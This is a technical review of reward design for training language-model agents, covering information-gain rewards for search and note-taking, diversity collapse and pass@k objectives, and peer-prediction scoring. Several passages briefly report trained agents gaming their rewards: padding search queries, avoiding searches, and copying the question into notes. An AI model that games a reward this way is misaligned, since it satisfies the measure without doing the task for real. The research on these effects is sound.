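Suppose an agent has to name the city where a film's director was born. Before any search, it gives the correct city a probability of 0.02. Its first search finds the director's name, which raises the probability to 0.04. Its second finds her biography, which mentions the film and several cities where she lived, and the probability rises to 0.40. In the third turn, the agent works out from the biography which city was her birthplace. It then searches again and gets the same page. The probability is now 0.80.

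The table shows each turn's information gain, in nats, under three baselines. We assume that random pages would not have changed the probability, and that under the last baseline each search's results are evaluated with only the question.

| Turn | Previous turn | Random pages | No retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the name | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2. Finds the biography | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.996 |
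| 3. Thinks, then repeats the search | 0.693 | 0 | 2.996 |

The choice of baseline matters most for the third turn. If the baseline is the previous turn, the third turn earns 0.693 because it doubled the probability, even though the search was useless. If the baseline is random pages, the comparison keeps the agent's new thought and replaces only the search results, so the repeated search earns nothing. If the baseline is no pages, the biography earns full credit both times.

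With a previous-turn baseline, the reward therefore depends on the order of events. The first search to find a fact gets the credit, as in Conitzer's marginal payment in a fixed order. If it takes two pages together to settle a question, the later one gets nearly all the credit. A turn can also earn a reward by undoing a drop in probability that the agent caused. The random-page baseline tests whether the pages were relevant, but it doesn't remove the effect of order, because it keeps everything the agent found in earlier turns.

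None of the three gives the first search much credit, although the agent needed the director's name to find her biography.

### The previous turn as the baseline

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), reward each turn before the answer as follows:

reward for a turn = log p(correct answer | everything so far) − log p(correct answer | everything up to the previous turn)

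For an answer of several tokens, they average the log-probability over the tokens. The version of the paper published in 2026 uses the rise in this log-probability, whereas the first version used the rise in the probability itself. To measure the probability, they add a sentence after each turn saying there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer. This increased training time by less than 0.02 per cent.

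The last turn gets an ordinary outcome reward, which is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one (the F1 score), or a penalty if the format is wrong. After rescaling the rewards within each group of 16 attempts, the method gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Before rescaling, the first search in the example would be credited with all 3.689 nats gained over the three turns, plus the reward for the answer. This solves the problem of the director's name, but it also gives early turns credit for later discoveries they did not contribute to.

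Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer factual questions with Google searches. The table shows average F1 scores on seven sets of questions.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The combination did much better than either reward alone, especially for the smaller model. Wang and colleagues say this is because a weak model's attempts more often all fail together. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, since average scores in Liang and colleagues' similar experiments varied by less than one point between training runs.

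For both models, information gain alone beat the outcome reward on all four sets that require combining several facts, and lost to it on all three sets that usually need only one. This pattern, which the middle row does not show, is what one would expect if the reward helps mainly by crediting intermediate discoveries. *A²TGPO* (2026) keeps the same reward for each turn and changes how far the training algorithm may move the model in response.

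### Random pages as the baseline

Liang and colleagues object that IGPO's reward mixes the effects of the agent's thought, its query and the pages it retrieved. They reward only the pages:

reward for a search = log p(correct answer | retrieved pages) − average log p(correct answer | random pages)

Both terms also include the question and everything the agent did beforehand. The random pages come from searches for other questions in the same training batch, and the average covers three sets of these pages. The comparison also replaces the short summary that the agent writes after reading the results.

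Another of their examples shows how much this can matter. The question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, which means the father of Wilhelm Wundt. The log-probability of the correct answer was −2.07 per token after the first search and −0.41 after the second. A previous-turn baseline would credit the second turn with 1.66. But when random pages replaced the second set of results, the log-probability still rose to −1.15, so the pages contributed only 0.74. The first page had already named Wundt's father, so the rest probably came from the agent's new thought, in which it stated that it needed to identify him.

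Removing the pages would also shorten the text, which might by itself change the model's probabilities. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 43.0 per cent with random pages as the baseline, 41.4 per cent with the least relevant results for the same query, and 40.3 per cent with no pages. Leaving out the information reward also gave 40.3 per cent.

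The reward goes only to the tokens of the search query:

advantage of a query token = the attempt's advantage + 0.3 × gain ÷ number of tokens in the query

In the Academy Award example, the useful first search had a gain of 1.58. If its query had six tokens, each token would receive a reward of 0.079, even though all five attempts failed. Dividing by the query's length is necessary because without it the agent learned to write needlessly long queries, and accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent.

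Liang and colleagues also ignore gains between −0.5 and 0.5, because these are unreliable when the model already knows the answer. For example, a sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed had a gain of −0.24, because the page it found mentioned 1887 as well as 1889 and made the model less sure of the correct year. They compress gains larger than 3 and reduce negative ones to a tenth of their size. When they left negative gains at full size, the agent learned to avoid searching. Its searches fell from about 1.85 per attempt to close to one, and its accuracy fell to 39.1 per cent, lower than with no information reward.

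The evidence for the full method is fairly strong. Across three training runs, it averaged 43.0 per cent, against 40.5 for AutoRefine, the method it builds on. The lead was between 2.1 and 3.5 points for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. AutoRefine already gives extra reward when the agent's summaries contain the correct answer, so the comparison measures what information gain adds to a reward that does more than check the final answer. This may be one reason the improvement is smaller than IGPO's.

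Liang and colleagues also report a higher average F1 score for IG-Search than for IGPO with a 3-billion-parameter model, 51.8 against 48.9. The two methods used different search systems and training questions, so this doesn't show that random pages are the better baseline. Nearly all of the lead comes from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two sets IG-Search was trained on. On the other five sets, the two methods' average scores are almost identical.

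### No evidence as the baseline

A reward based on the correct answer's exact wording can penalize a model that would have phrased it differently. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, compare meanings instead. Their method, InfoReasoner, samples 12 answers with the retrieved evidence and 12 without it. A separate language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

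The spread of probability over these groups measures how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer. A designer could reward a fall in that uncertainty without knowing the correct answer, but, as with reasoning steps, the model may only have become confident in a mistake. Suppose a model considers four answers equally likely, and a misleading page moves it to 0.85 on a wrong one and 0.05 on each of the others. Its uncertainty falls by 0.80 nats, although the correct answer has become five times less likely. Hu and colleagues recognize this problem and train with a different reward, which does require the correct answer:

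reward for a search = log p(correct group | with evidence) − log p(correct group | without evidence)

Sampling makes this harder to measure on difficult questions. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer, 12 samples will include that answer only 11 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, there is no correct group to measure.

The reward for the whole attempt is 1 if the answer is correct, plus 0.6 times the average gain per search. GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, so training can't favor a good search over a wasted one in the same attempt. Repeating a good search can even increase the reward. In the film director example, the repeated search raises the average gain from 1.84 to 2.23.

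With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on the same seven sets of questions was 34.6 per cent, compared with 29.9 without the information term. This probably overstates the benefit, because the term's weight in that result, 0.6, was the best of five tried on those test questions. The other four gave between 30.4 and 32.7 per cent, and accuracy showed no clear pattern as the weight increased. All five did better than the outcome reward alone, by an average of 2.3 points. These scores aren't comparable with those in *IG-Search*. The 3-billion-parameter AutoRefine model scores 40.5 per cent there but 21.7 per cent in Hu and colleagues' table.

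InfoMem, the method for agents that read a long document in pieces and take notes, uses a similar baseline. It compares the agent's final notes with no notes:

gain = [log p(correct answer | question, notes) − log p(correct answer | question)] ÷ tokens in the answer

Han and colleagues first tested whether this measure could distinguish a passage that supported an answer from two altered copies with false facts. The measure scored 0.98 on a scale where always ranking the true passage first would score 1 and guessing would score 0.61. Measures of text similarity scored 0.71 to 0.73.

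In training, InfoMem gives the information reward only to attempts with a correct answer. It rescales their gains to an average of zero and adds 0.2 times the result to the reward of 1 for being correct. This helps to separate good notes from bad ones only among successful attempts, so the model still learns nothing when every attempt fails.

The rescaling also cancels the baseline, which is the same for every attempt at a question. When only one attempt succeeds, the method skips the rescaling and the baseline remains. The baseline largely cancels in InfoReasoner too, except when comparing attempts that search with attempts that don't. IG-Search adds the gain without subtracting a group average, so its baseline determines whether a search becomes more or less likely. This may be why choosing the wrong baseline did so much damage.

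Han and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 512 questions, each with 200 documents to read. The table shows percentage scores on three tests of reading or remembering long texts.

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | InfoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpusQA | 14.6 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| LongMemEval | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| RULER | 13.3 | 34.7 | 36.8 |

InfoMem also led on a fourth test, but every model scored below 0.3 per cent on it. The improvements of two to three points are modest and come from one small model trained on little data.

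Two further experiments show that the details of the information term matter. Without the rescaling, the CorpusQA score fell to 16.1, slightly below the score with the outcome reward alone. When Han and colleagues rewarded notes for making the question more likely instead of the answer, the agent began copying the question into its notes and scored only 26.2 on RULER.

### Whether to reward failed attempts

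Han and colleagues also tried rewarding information gain in failed attempts, alone or together with successful ones. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Liang and colleagues, however, consider learning from failed attempts one of the main advantages of their method.

A likely explanation is that the methods reward different tokens. InfoMem gives the same advantage to everything the agent wrote, including its final answer, so rewarding a failed attempt for good notes also makes the wrong answer more likely. IG-Search rewards only the query, and IGPO gives the last turn only the outcome reward. When Liang and colleagues spread the reward over all tokens, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 41.3 per cent. The explanation remains uncertain because accuracy did not collapse in that test, and the tasks and models differed.

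Failed attempts can contain useful reading. In the *CIGPO* experiments, attempts that broke the required answer format had an average gain of 2.97, compared with 2.10 for properly formatted wrong answers. But they also took more turns, and the gain per turn was about the same. *CIGPO* suggests that future work withhold the information reward from badly formatted attempts.

### Other ways to measure and use the gain

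*TIPS* measures the gain from each turn with a separate teacher model instead of the model in training. The reward is based on how much the turn raises the probability the teacher assigns to the correct answer. The agent therefore can't get a higher reward just because its own probabilities have changed, but the reward depends on how well the teacher can use the evidence.

*InfoPO* deals with user requests that leave out something important. It rewards a turn when the resulting feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. The reward doesn't depend on a correct answer, so it can be used when a request has no single right response, but it can also reward a change for the worse.

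A designer can also use information gain to decide where to use computation, rather than adding the gain to the reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) arranges an agent's attempts as a branching tree and is more likely to continue the branches that have been most informative. The model then trains on more of the promising attempts with the same number of searches.

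## The case for rewarding different correct answers

A programmer who has tests for a program can ask a language model for 50 versions and keep any version that passes. Repeating a version does not help, whether it passed or failed, so the programmer wants attempts that differ. But an accuracy reward scores each attempt separately, so every copy of a correct solution gets the same credit. Training with this reward often leads to diversity collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few kinds of solution.

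### How sampling narrows a policy

The accuracy reward treats all correct solutions alike, so it doesn't favor the collapse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* attributes the collapse to sampling. Suppose a policy gives correct solution A with probability 0.4, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. In a group of ten attempts, A appears four times on average and B once. GRPO gives every correct attempt in the group the same advantage, so training reinforces A four times as much as B. A then appears more often in the next group, and its lead over B grows faster as it widens.

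B may also drop out altogether. At a probability of 0.1, B is missing from 35 per cent of groups of ten, and at 0.01 from 90 per cent. Whenever B is missing, training shifts some of its probability to the solutions that did appear. B then has little chance of recovering, because the model can't reinforce a solution it doesn't sample.

This happens even when the correct outputs start out equally likely. In a small simulation with three such outputs, GRPO favored whichever one happened to appear more often, until the model produced almost nothing else. The model's existing preferences and luck therefore determine which correct solution it keeps producing.

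### Measuring the collapse

Researchers usually look for diversity collapse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a question has an independent probability p of being correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k on a question depends only on k and p, the probability that a single sample is correct, so a policy that repeats one correct solution scores the same as one that spreads the same probability over ten. Pass@k falls on questions where training lowers p, for example because they need an approach the model no longer uses. If training raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 on one question and lowers it from 0.1 to 0 on another, average pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 0.45, but average pass@16 falls from 0.91 to 0.50.

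Several research teams have found this pattern with GRPO. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a model to write programs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained one to write database queries. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained one on mathematics. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

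| Test | Source | One attempt | Several attempts | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programs) | Bagirov and colleagues | 21.1 → 25.7 | 54.1 → 51.6 | 128 |
| Bird (database queries) | Li and colleagues | 42.4 → 58.5 | 75.0 → 67.7 | 16 |
| Spider (database queries) | Li and colleagues | 71.0 → 73.0 | 93.2 → 80.6 | 16 |
| MATH-500 | Chen and colleagues | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 | 256 |
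| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Chen and colleagues | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 | 256 |

Pass@k doesn't always decline. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics, average pass@k over seven test sets fell from 55.1 to 51.8 for a Llama model but rose from 65.4 to 67.7 for a Qwen model. The Qwen model improved so much at single attempts that its pass@k rose on most of the sets, though it fell on the two hardest.

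Because pass@k can't show whether correct answers differ, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench. It has five kinds of task with many valid solutions, such as coloring a graph so that no neighbors match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording doesn't count as variety. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same question are different solutions:

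pairwise diversity = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

Here each q is a solution's share of the correct answers. Counting different correct answers would measure accuracy as well as variety. A policy that is right 20 per cent of the time, with its correct answers split evenly between two solutions, finds an average of 1.14 different solutions in eight attempts. One that is right 90 per cent of the time, with its correct answers split 95 to 5, finds 1.31. Pairwise diversity is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.095 for the second.

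d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three accuracy-based methods on each kind of task. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one of the methods it could do so for only 22.

Leading commercial models also repeat themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol colored 128 harder graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each graph produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. On the Python problems, 512 attempts turned up between one and four of several hundred solutions. These figures don't show that reinforcement learning causes the repetition, because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished models.

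### Credit for succeeding when the other attempts fail

A designer who cares about pass@k can train on it directly. Its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so:

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × gradient of p

An accuracy reward follows the gradient of p. The extra factor reflects how often a correct attempt changes the result of its group. An attempt changes the result of a group of k only if it is correct and the other k − 1 all fail, which happens to a correct attempt with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. If p is 0.3 and k is 4, pass@4 is 0.76 and the chance that the other three all fail is 0.343, so a correct attempt receives credit about a third of the time. This has the same form as pivotal payment, and it resembles the minority reward except that one other success is enough to remove the credit.

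Since any of the four attempts could be the one that succeeds, the full factor is 4 × 0.343, or 1.372. It rises to 3.88 when p is 0.01 and falls to 0.004 when p is 0.9. The pass@k reward therefore shifts training from questions the model usually gets right to questions it rarely gets right. It rewards an attempt for being correct when the others are not, but it doesn't favor an unusual correct solution over a common one, because the other attempts are equally likely to fail in either case.

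GRPO's rescaling can cancel the effect of pass@k training. If the designer samples eight attempts and averages each one's credit over all the groups of four it could belong to, every correct attempt gets the same credit and every wrong one gets none. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as ordinary training, or all zeros if fewer than three attempts failed. Pass@k training therefore needs its own way to calculate advantages.

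*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests one such method on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, the method raised average pass@64 on five sets of mathematics problems by 0.2 to 3.1 points but lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points, which is a large loss for a user who will ask only once.

### The best of several graded attempts

A program can pass some of its tests and fail others. When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, their model's pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 21.1 to 9.2 per cent. Rewarding the share of tests passed worked better, so they used max@k, a version of pass@k for graded scores that takes the average score of the best of k attempts.

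To train on max@k, they consider every set of k attempts that can be drawn from a larger group. The new reward for an attempt is:

reward = sum of the best scores in the sets that include the attempt ÷ number of all sets

The table shows the rewards for four programs when k is 2, which gives six sets.

| Tests passed | Score minus average | max@2 reward | max@2 reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
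| 20% | −0.35 | 0.333 | −0.050 |
| 40% | −0.15 | 0.333 | −0.050 |
| 60% | +0.05 | 0.367 | −0.017 |
| 100% | +0.45 | 0.500 | +0.117 |

Training on ordinary scores makes the third program more likely because it is above average, but training on max@2 makes it less likely because it is the better of two only when the best program isn't in the pair. Max@2 therefore encourages occasional excellent attempts over reliably decent ones. Like pass@k, it rewards quality rather than difference for its own sake.

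Bagirov and colleagues credit this calculation to earlier work by Walder and Karkhanis, and extend it to training on attempts from a slightly older copy of the model. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, their method raised max@128 from 0.619 to 0.710, while the next best method reached 0.673. With the same number of updates, its advantage over ordinary training was smaller on CodeContests (0.718 against 0.701) and LiveCodeBench (0.616 against 0.608). Ordinary training reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench after four passes through the training data instead of one, so longer training can make up a difference that small.

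### Spreading probability evenly over correct solutions

The method that gives *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* its name (UCPO) rewards variety among correct solutions directly. It maximises:

log Z − τ × KL(u‖q)

Z is the total probability of a correct answer. The second term is a penalty equal to τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between u, an even split over the correct solutions, and q, the policy's actual split. If solution A has 80 per cent of the correct probability and B has 20 per cent, the penalty is 0.223τ. If each has half, the penalty is zero. The best policy is always correct and gives every correct solution the same probability. It also loses the least in the worst case if a change in the task rules out some solutions.

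UCPO gives the correct attempts the same total credit as GRPO but divides it differently. A share τ goes to the attempts in inverse proportion to their probability, and the rest is split equally among them. In the earlier example, a group of ten contains four copies of A and one of B. GRPO gives A 80 per cent of the credit and B 20 per cent. With τ at 0.5, the split is 65 to 35, and with τ at 1 it is even.

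Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points across the three models. Pass@1 fell by 2.0 points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. Correct solutions also became more varied, as the share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

UCPO thus gives extra credit for differences among correct answers. This credit carries no information about the question being answered, and any gain in pass@k must come from other questions where the rarer approach is needed. A weakness is that the formula treats each distinct text as a separate solution, although the theory groups texts by reasoning strategy. A long-winded version of a familiar proof has a low probability, so it could receive much of the extra credit.

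### Keeping what the original model could do

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy protects variety only weakly. Li and colleagues point out that the direction of the divergence matters. The standard version, reverse KL, averages over the new policy's answers, whereas forward KL averages over the original model's.

Suppose the original model split its probability evenly between two solutions, and training has moved it to 0.99 and 0.01. Reverse KL is then 0.637 and cannot exceed 0.693, even if the second solution's probability falls to zero. Forward KL is 1.614 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so only forward KL heavily penalizes abandoning a solution.

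Before training, Li and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times. They treated a question as mastered if at least six answers were correct (seven for Qwen models), and stored correct answers from the original model. During training, they applied only the divergence penalty to mastered questions and only the accuracy reward to the others. A second version used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Bird queries. The last column averages pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 scores on six sets of mathematics problems, a subject not covered in training.

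| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Reverse KL preserved as much as forward KL on the Bird queries, but on unfamiliar tasks it lost a fifth of the model's mathematical ability, while forward KL kept all of it. None of the methods in the table kept the original pass@16 on either set of queries. When Li and colleagues applied both the accuracy reward and the penalty to every question, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6, above the original model's score, but single-attempt accuracy dropped to 57.4.

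These penalties preserve the variety the original model had, so they can't help with a question that model never answered correctly. They don't reward new information or new solutions.

### Numbered strategies

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a label such as "Strategy 3" before each question and reward the model for writing something that depends on the label. For an answer written under label z, the extra reward adds up the following over the answer's tokens:

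log p(token | question, z, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

The second probability is an average over all the labels. Suppose there are two labels, and a token has a probability of 0.4 under its own label and 0.1 under the other. The average is 0.25, so the token's reward is 0.470 nats. If the labels don't affect the model's probabilities, every token's reward is zero. The average reward estimates the mutual information between the label and the answer, given the question. Shah and colleagues add it to the ordinary accuracy reward and the drift penalty. After training, a user who wants k attempts asks once with each of k labels.

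Training a model to use different strategies can help even if its average success rate stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so two attempts succeed at least once 51 per cent of the time. If training produces one strategy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another that never does, the average is still 30 per cent, but trying both succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues prove that the improvement in pass@k has a lower and an upper limit that rise with the mutual information. Their proof assumes that the more a strategy's answers differ from the original model's, the more its chance of success must also differ, in either direction. This may not hold, because a label might change only the wording of the answers and not how often they are correct.

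The extra reward is for information about the label, not the correct answer, so a model can earn it for different answers whether or not they are right. On GSM8K, training on 2,000 problems raised pass@k by 3.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B without lowering pass@1, and by about 3 per cent for a Llama model. The training made a third, smaller model worse. Pass@k also rose for the Qwen and Llama models when training used no correct answers, which suggests that rewarding difference alone can help a model that is already fairly accurate.

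### Replaying one example of each solution

All the methods that reweight current attempts have trouble with a solution the model no longer samples. In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues proposed storing such solutions. The first time the model finds a correct solution to a training question, their method saves that answer. It then regularly trains the model to reproduce the saved answers, minimising:

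replay loss = −average of [log p(saved answer | question) ÷ tokens in the answer]

The average gives each solution equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times. The accuracy reward doesn't change. The main version, Re:Max, adds replay to a training method called MaxRL.

With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and five training runs, Re:Max raised average pass@8 on ModeBench by 90 per cent over Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Some of these gains may be due to MaxRL, but adding replay to Dr. GRPO also improved both measures at three model sizes. Replay beat UCPO and seven other methods on the five-task averages, though only for the smallest model.

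When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of weighting them equally, average accuracy was no different but variety was lower. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from extra practice on past successes, and the equal weighting adds the variety. Replay requires additional training but no additional sampling.

The variety has some practical value. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option from a task, such as a color or ingredient, the models trained with replay were more likely to have a answer that was still valid among eight they had already given. The method can only preserve solutions that the model finds, and it needs a program that can tell them apart, which is available for graph colorings but not for most essays or proofs.

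### Whether the decline comes from overtraining

Yue and colleagues (2025) took falling pass@k as evidence that RLVR doesn't extend what a model can solve. Chen and colleagues argue that training does enable models to solve new problems, but that continued practice on solved problems causes larger losses elsewhere.

Their argument starts from the pass@k factor, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. If one attempt in eight at a problem is correct, the best estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already within about a thousand-trillionth of 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy. Over 20 passes through 7,500 training problems, the share of problems with at least seven correct attempts out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from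 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

To test whether training lets the model solve new problems, Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model solved some of them early in training, but over time it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could once solve. Such changes can occur by chance. If the model's chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt stays the same, and the two evaluations produce one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to come from either evaluation. If they produce five correct answers, all five would come from the later evaluation only about 3 per cent of the time.

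A second experiment trained separate models on problems grouped by how many of eight attempts were correct. Training only on problems with no correct attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on both harder test sets, while training on problems with more correct attempts tended to lower it. GRPO gets no signal from problems where every attempt fails, so the researchers instead gave each wrong attempt a negative reward, which moves probability towards answers the model hasn't tried.

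This is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters, but weaker evidence that training creates new abilities. If the model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 256 attempts fail 77 per cent of the time. If training raises that chance to 0.01, pass@256 rises from 0.23 to 0.92, although the model could already solve the problem occasionally. The group of problems with no successes also includes some that the model can already solve. If its chance on each attempt is 0.05, eight attempts in a row fail 66 per cent of the time, even though at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

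The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by the pass@k factor averaged over the values of p that are plausible given the eight attempts. With k set to 16, problems with no correct attempts get 67 per cent of the weight, those with one get 23 per cent, and those with four or more get none. BBG also reduces the weight of correct attempts to 0.3, as in the earlier method W-RF. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256.

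| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG, 20 passes | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four sets and kept most of the gain in pass@1. Simply stopping after five passes recovered much of the loss, which supports the overtraining explanation. BBG's largest advantage is on AIME 2025, where ten points equals three problems out of 30. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training run per method.

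The overtraining and sampling explanations are compatible. Sampling explains how a policy narrows on a single question, and overtraining explains why so much training goes to questions where narrowing has no benefit. A designer could combine BBG with UCPO's even spread over correct solutions, since BBG changes which problems the model trains on and UCPO changes how correct attempts at the same problem share credit.

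## The case for rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Most of the rewards described so far require someone to learn the correct answer eventually. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, list several cases where nobody can. A product's quality may be a matter of opinion, or only its owners may know how often it breaks down. The outcome may come too late to reward anyone, or it may depend on the report itself. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make her own negative rating come true. Miller and his co-authors therefore proposed scoring each person's report against someone else's, a method they named peer prediction.

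### Why agreement is the wrong reward

The simplest reward of this kind would pay people for agreeing, but it can give them a reason to lie. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Good products satisfy 85 per cent of buyers and poor ones 45 per cent. A dissatisfied buyer concludes that the product is probably poor, but she still gives the next buyer a 54 per cent chance of being satisfied. If her payment depended on agreeing with that buyer, she would do best to report that she was satisfied.

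Under peer prediction, the organizer turns a buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. A report of "dissatisfied" becomes a 54 per cent chance that the other buyer is satisfied, and "satisfied" becomes a 71 per cent chance. With the log score, a dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.76 if she claims to be satisfied. The organizer does the updating, so she doesn't have to calculate anything.

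This argument assumes that the other buyer is honest. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but there are others. If everyone always reports "satisfied", each report earns −0.34, whereas honest reports earn −0.63 on average. No buyer would want to be the only one to report something else, although the organizer would learn nothing from the reports.

The organizer also needs to know how common good products are and how many buyers each kind satisfies. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. A buyer who knows something the organizer doesn't may still distort her report to correct the forecast, so they also suggest letting buyers report such beliefs, preferably before trying the product.

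Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the organizer's need to know these probabilities. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The reward for the answer is:

reward = log(actual share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

(Prelec averages the logarithms of the predictions.) A separate term rewards accurate predictions.

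Suppose many buyers try a poor product. Fifty-five per cent are dissatisfied, but the average prediction of that share was only about 37 per cent, so "dissatisfied" scores 0.38. "Satisfied" scores −0.30 because it is less common than people predicted. A dissatisfied buyer doesn't know that the product is poor, but she expects to score 0.15 with an honest answer and −0.19 with the opposite one. This is because her own experience makes dissatisfaction seem more common to her than it does to satisfied buyers, so she expects the others, on average, to underestimate it.

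Respondents must still have the same prior beliefs, though the organizer doesn't need to know them. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page describes projects that apply the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and forecasts of political events.

### Scoring language models against each other

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models that may be too capable for any available judge to check. Several participant models answer the same question. In each round, one answer is the source, another is the target, and a separate model called the expert tries to predict the target:

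reward for the source = log p(target's answer | question, source's answer) − log p(target's answer | question)

This is the information gain from earlier sections, with another participant's answer in place of the correct one. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every combination of source, target and expert, then adds up the rewards each participant earns as a source. Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role an answer will play.

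To calculate the first probability, the researchers tell the expert that Alice and Bob are students who answer independently, then show it three earlier questions with both students' answers and a new question with Alice's answer. They calculate, word by word, the probability that the expert gives to Bob's actual answer. For the second probability, they leave out everything Alice wrote. Most of the text in the answers is reasoning.

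Suppose two participants, a source and a target, answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of the time. Before the expert is given the source's answer, it assigns the target's answer a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, it assigns 0.68 to the source's answer and 0.32 to the other. The source therefore earns log(0.68/0.5), or 0.307 nats, when the two agree and loses 0.446 nats when they disagree, for an average gain of 0.066 nats.

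The table compares this with two other strategies. The expert may assume that the source is honest, or it may have learned what the source really does.

| Source's strategy | Agreement | Average reward if the expert assumes honesty | Average reward if the expert knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 68% | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Random answer | 50% | −0.069 | 0 |
| Opposite of its honest answer | 32% | −0.205 | 0.066 |

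### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. If everyone else is honest, the expert predicts from the correct probabilities for honest answers. Changing an answer then lowers the source's expected reward by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

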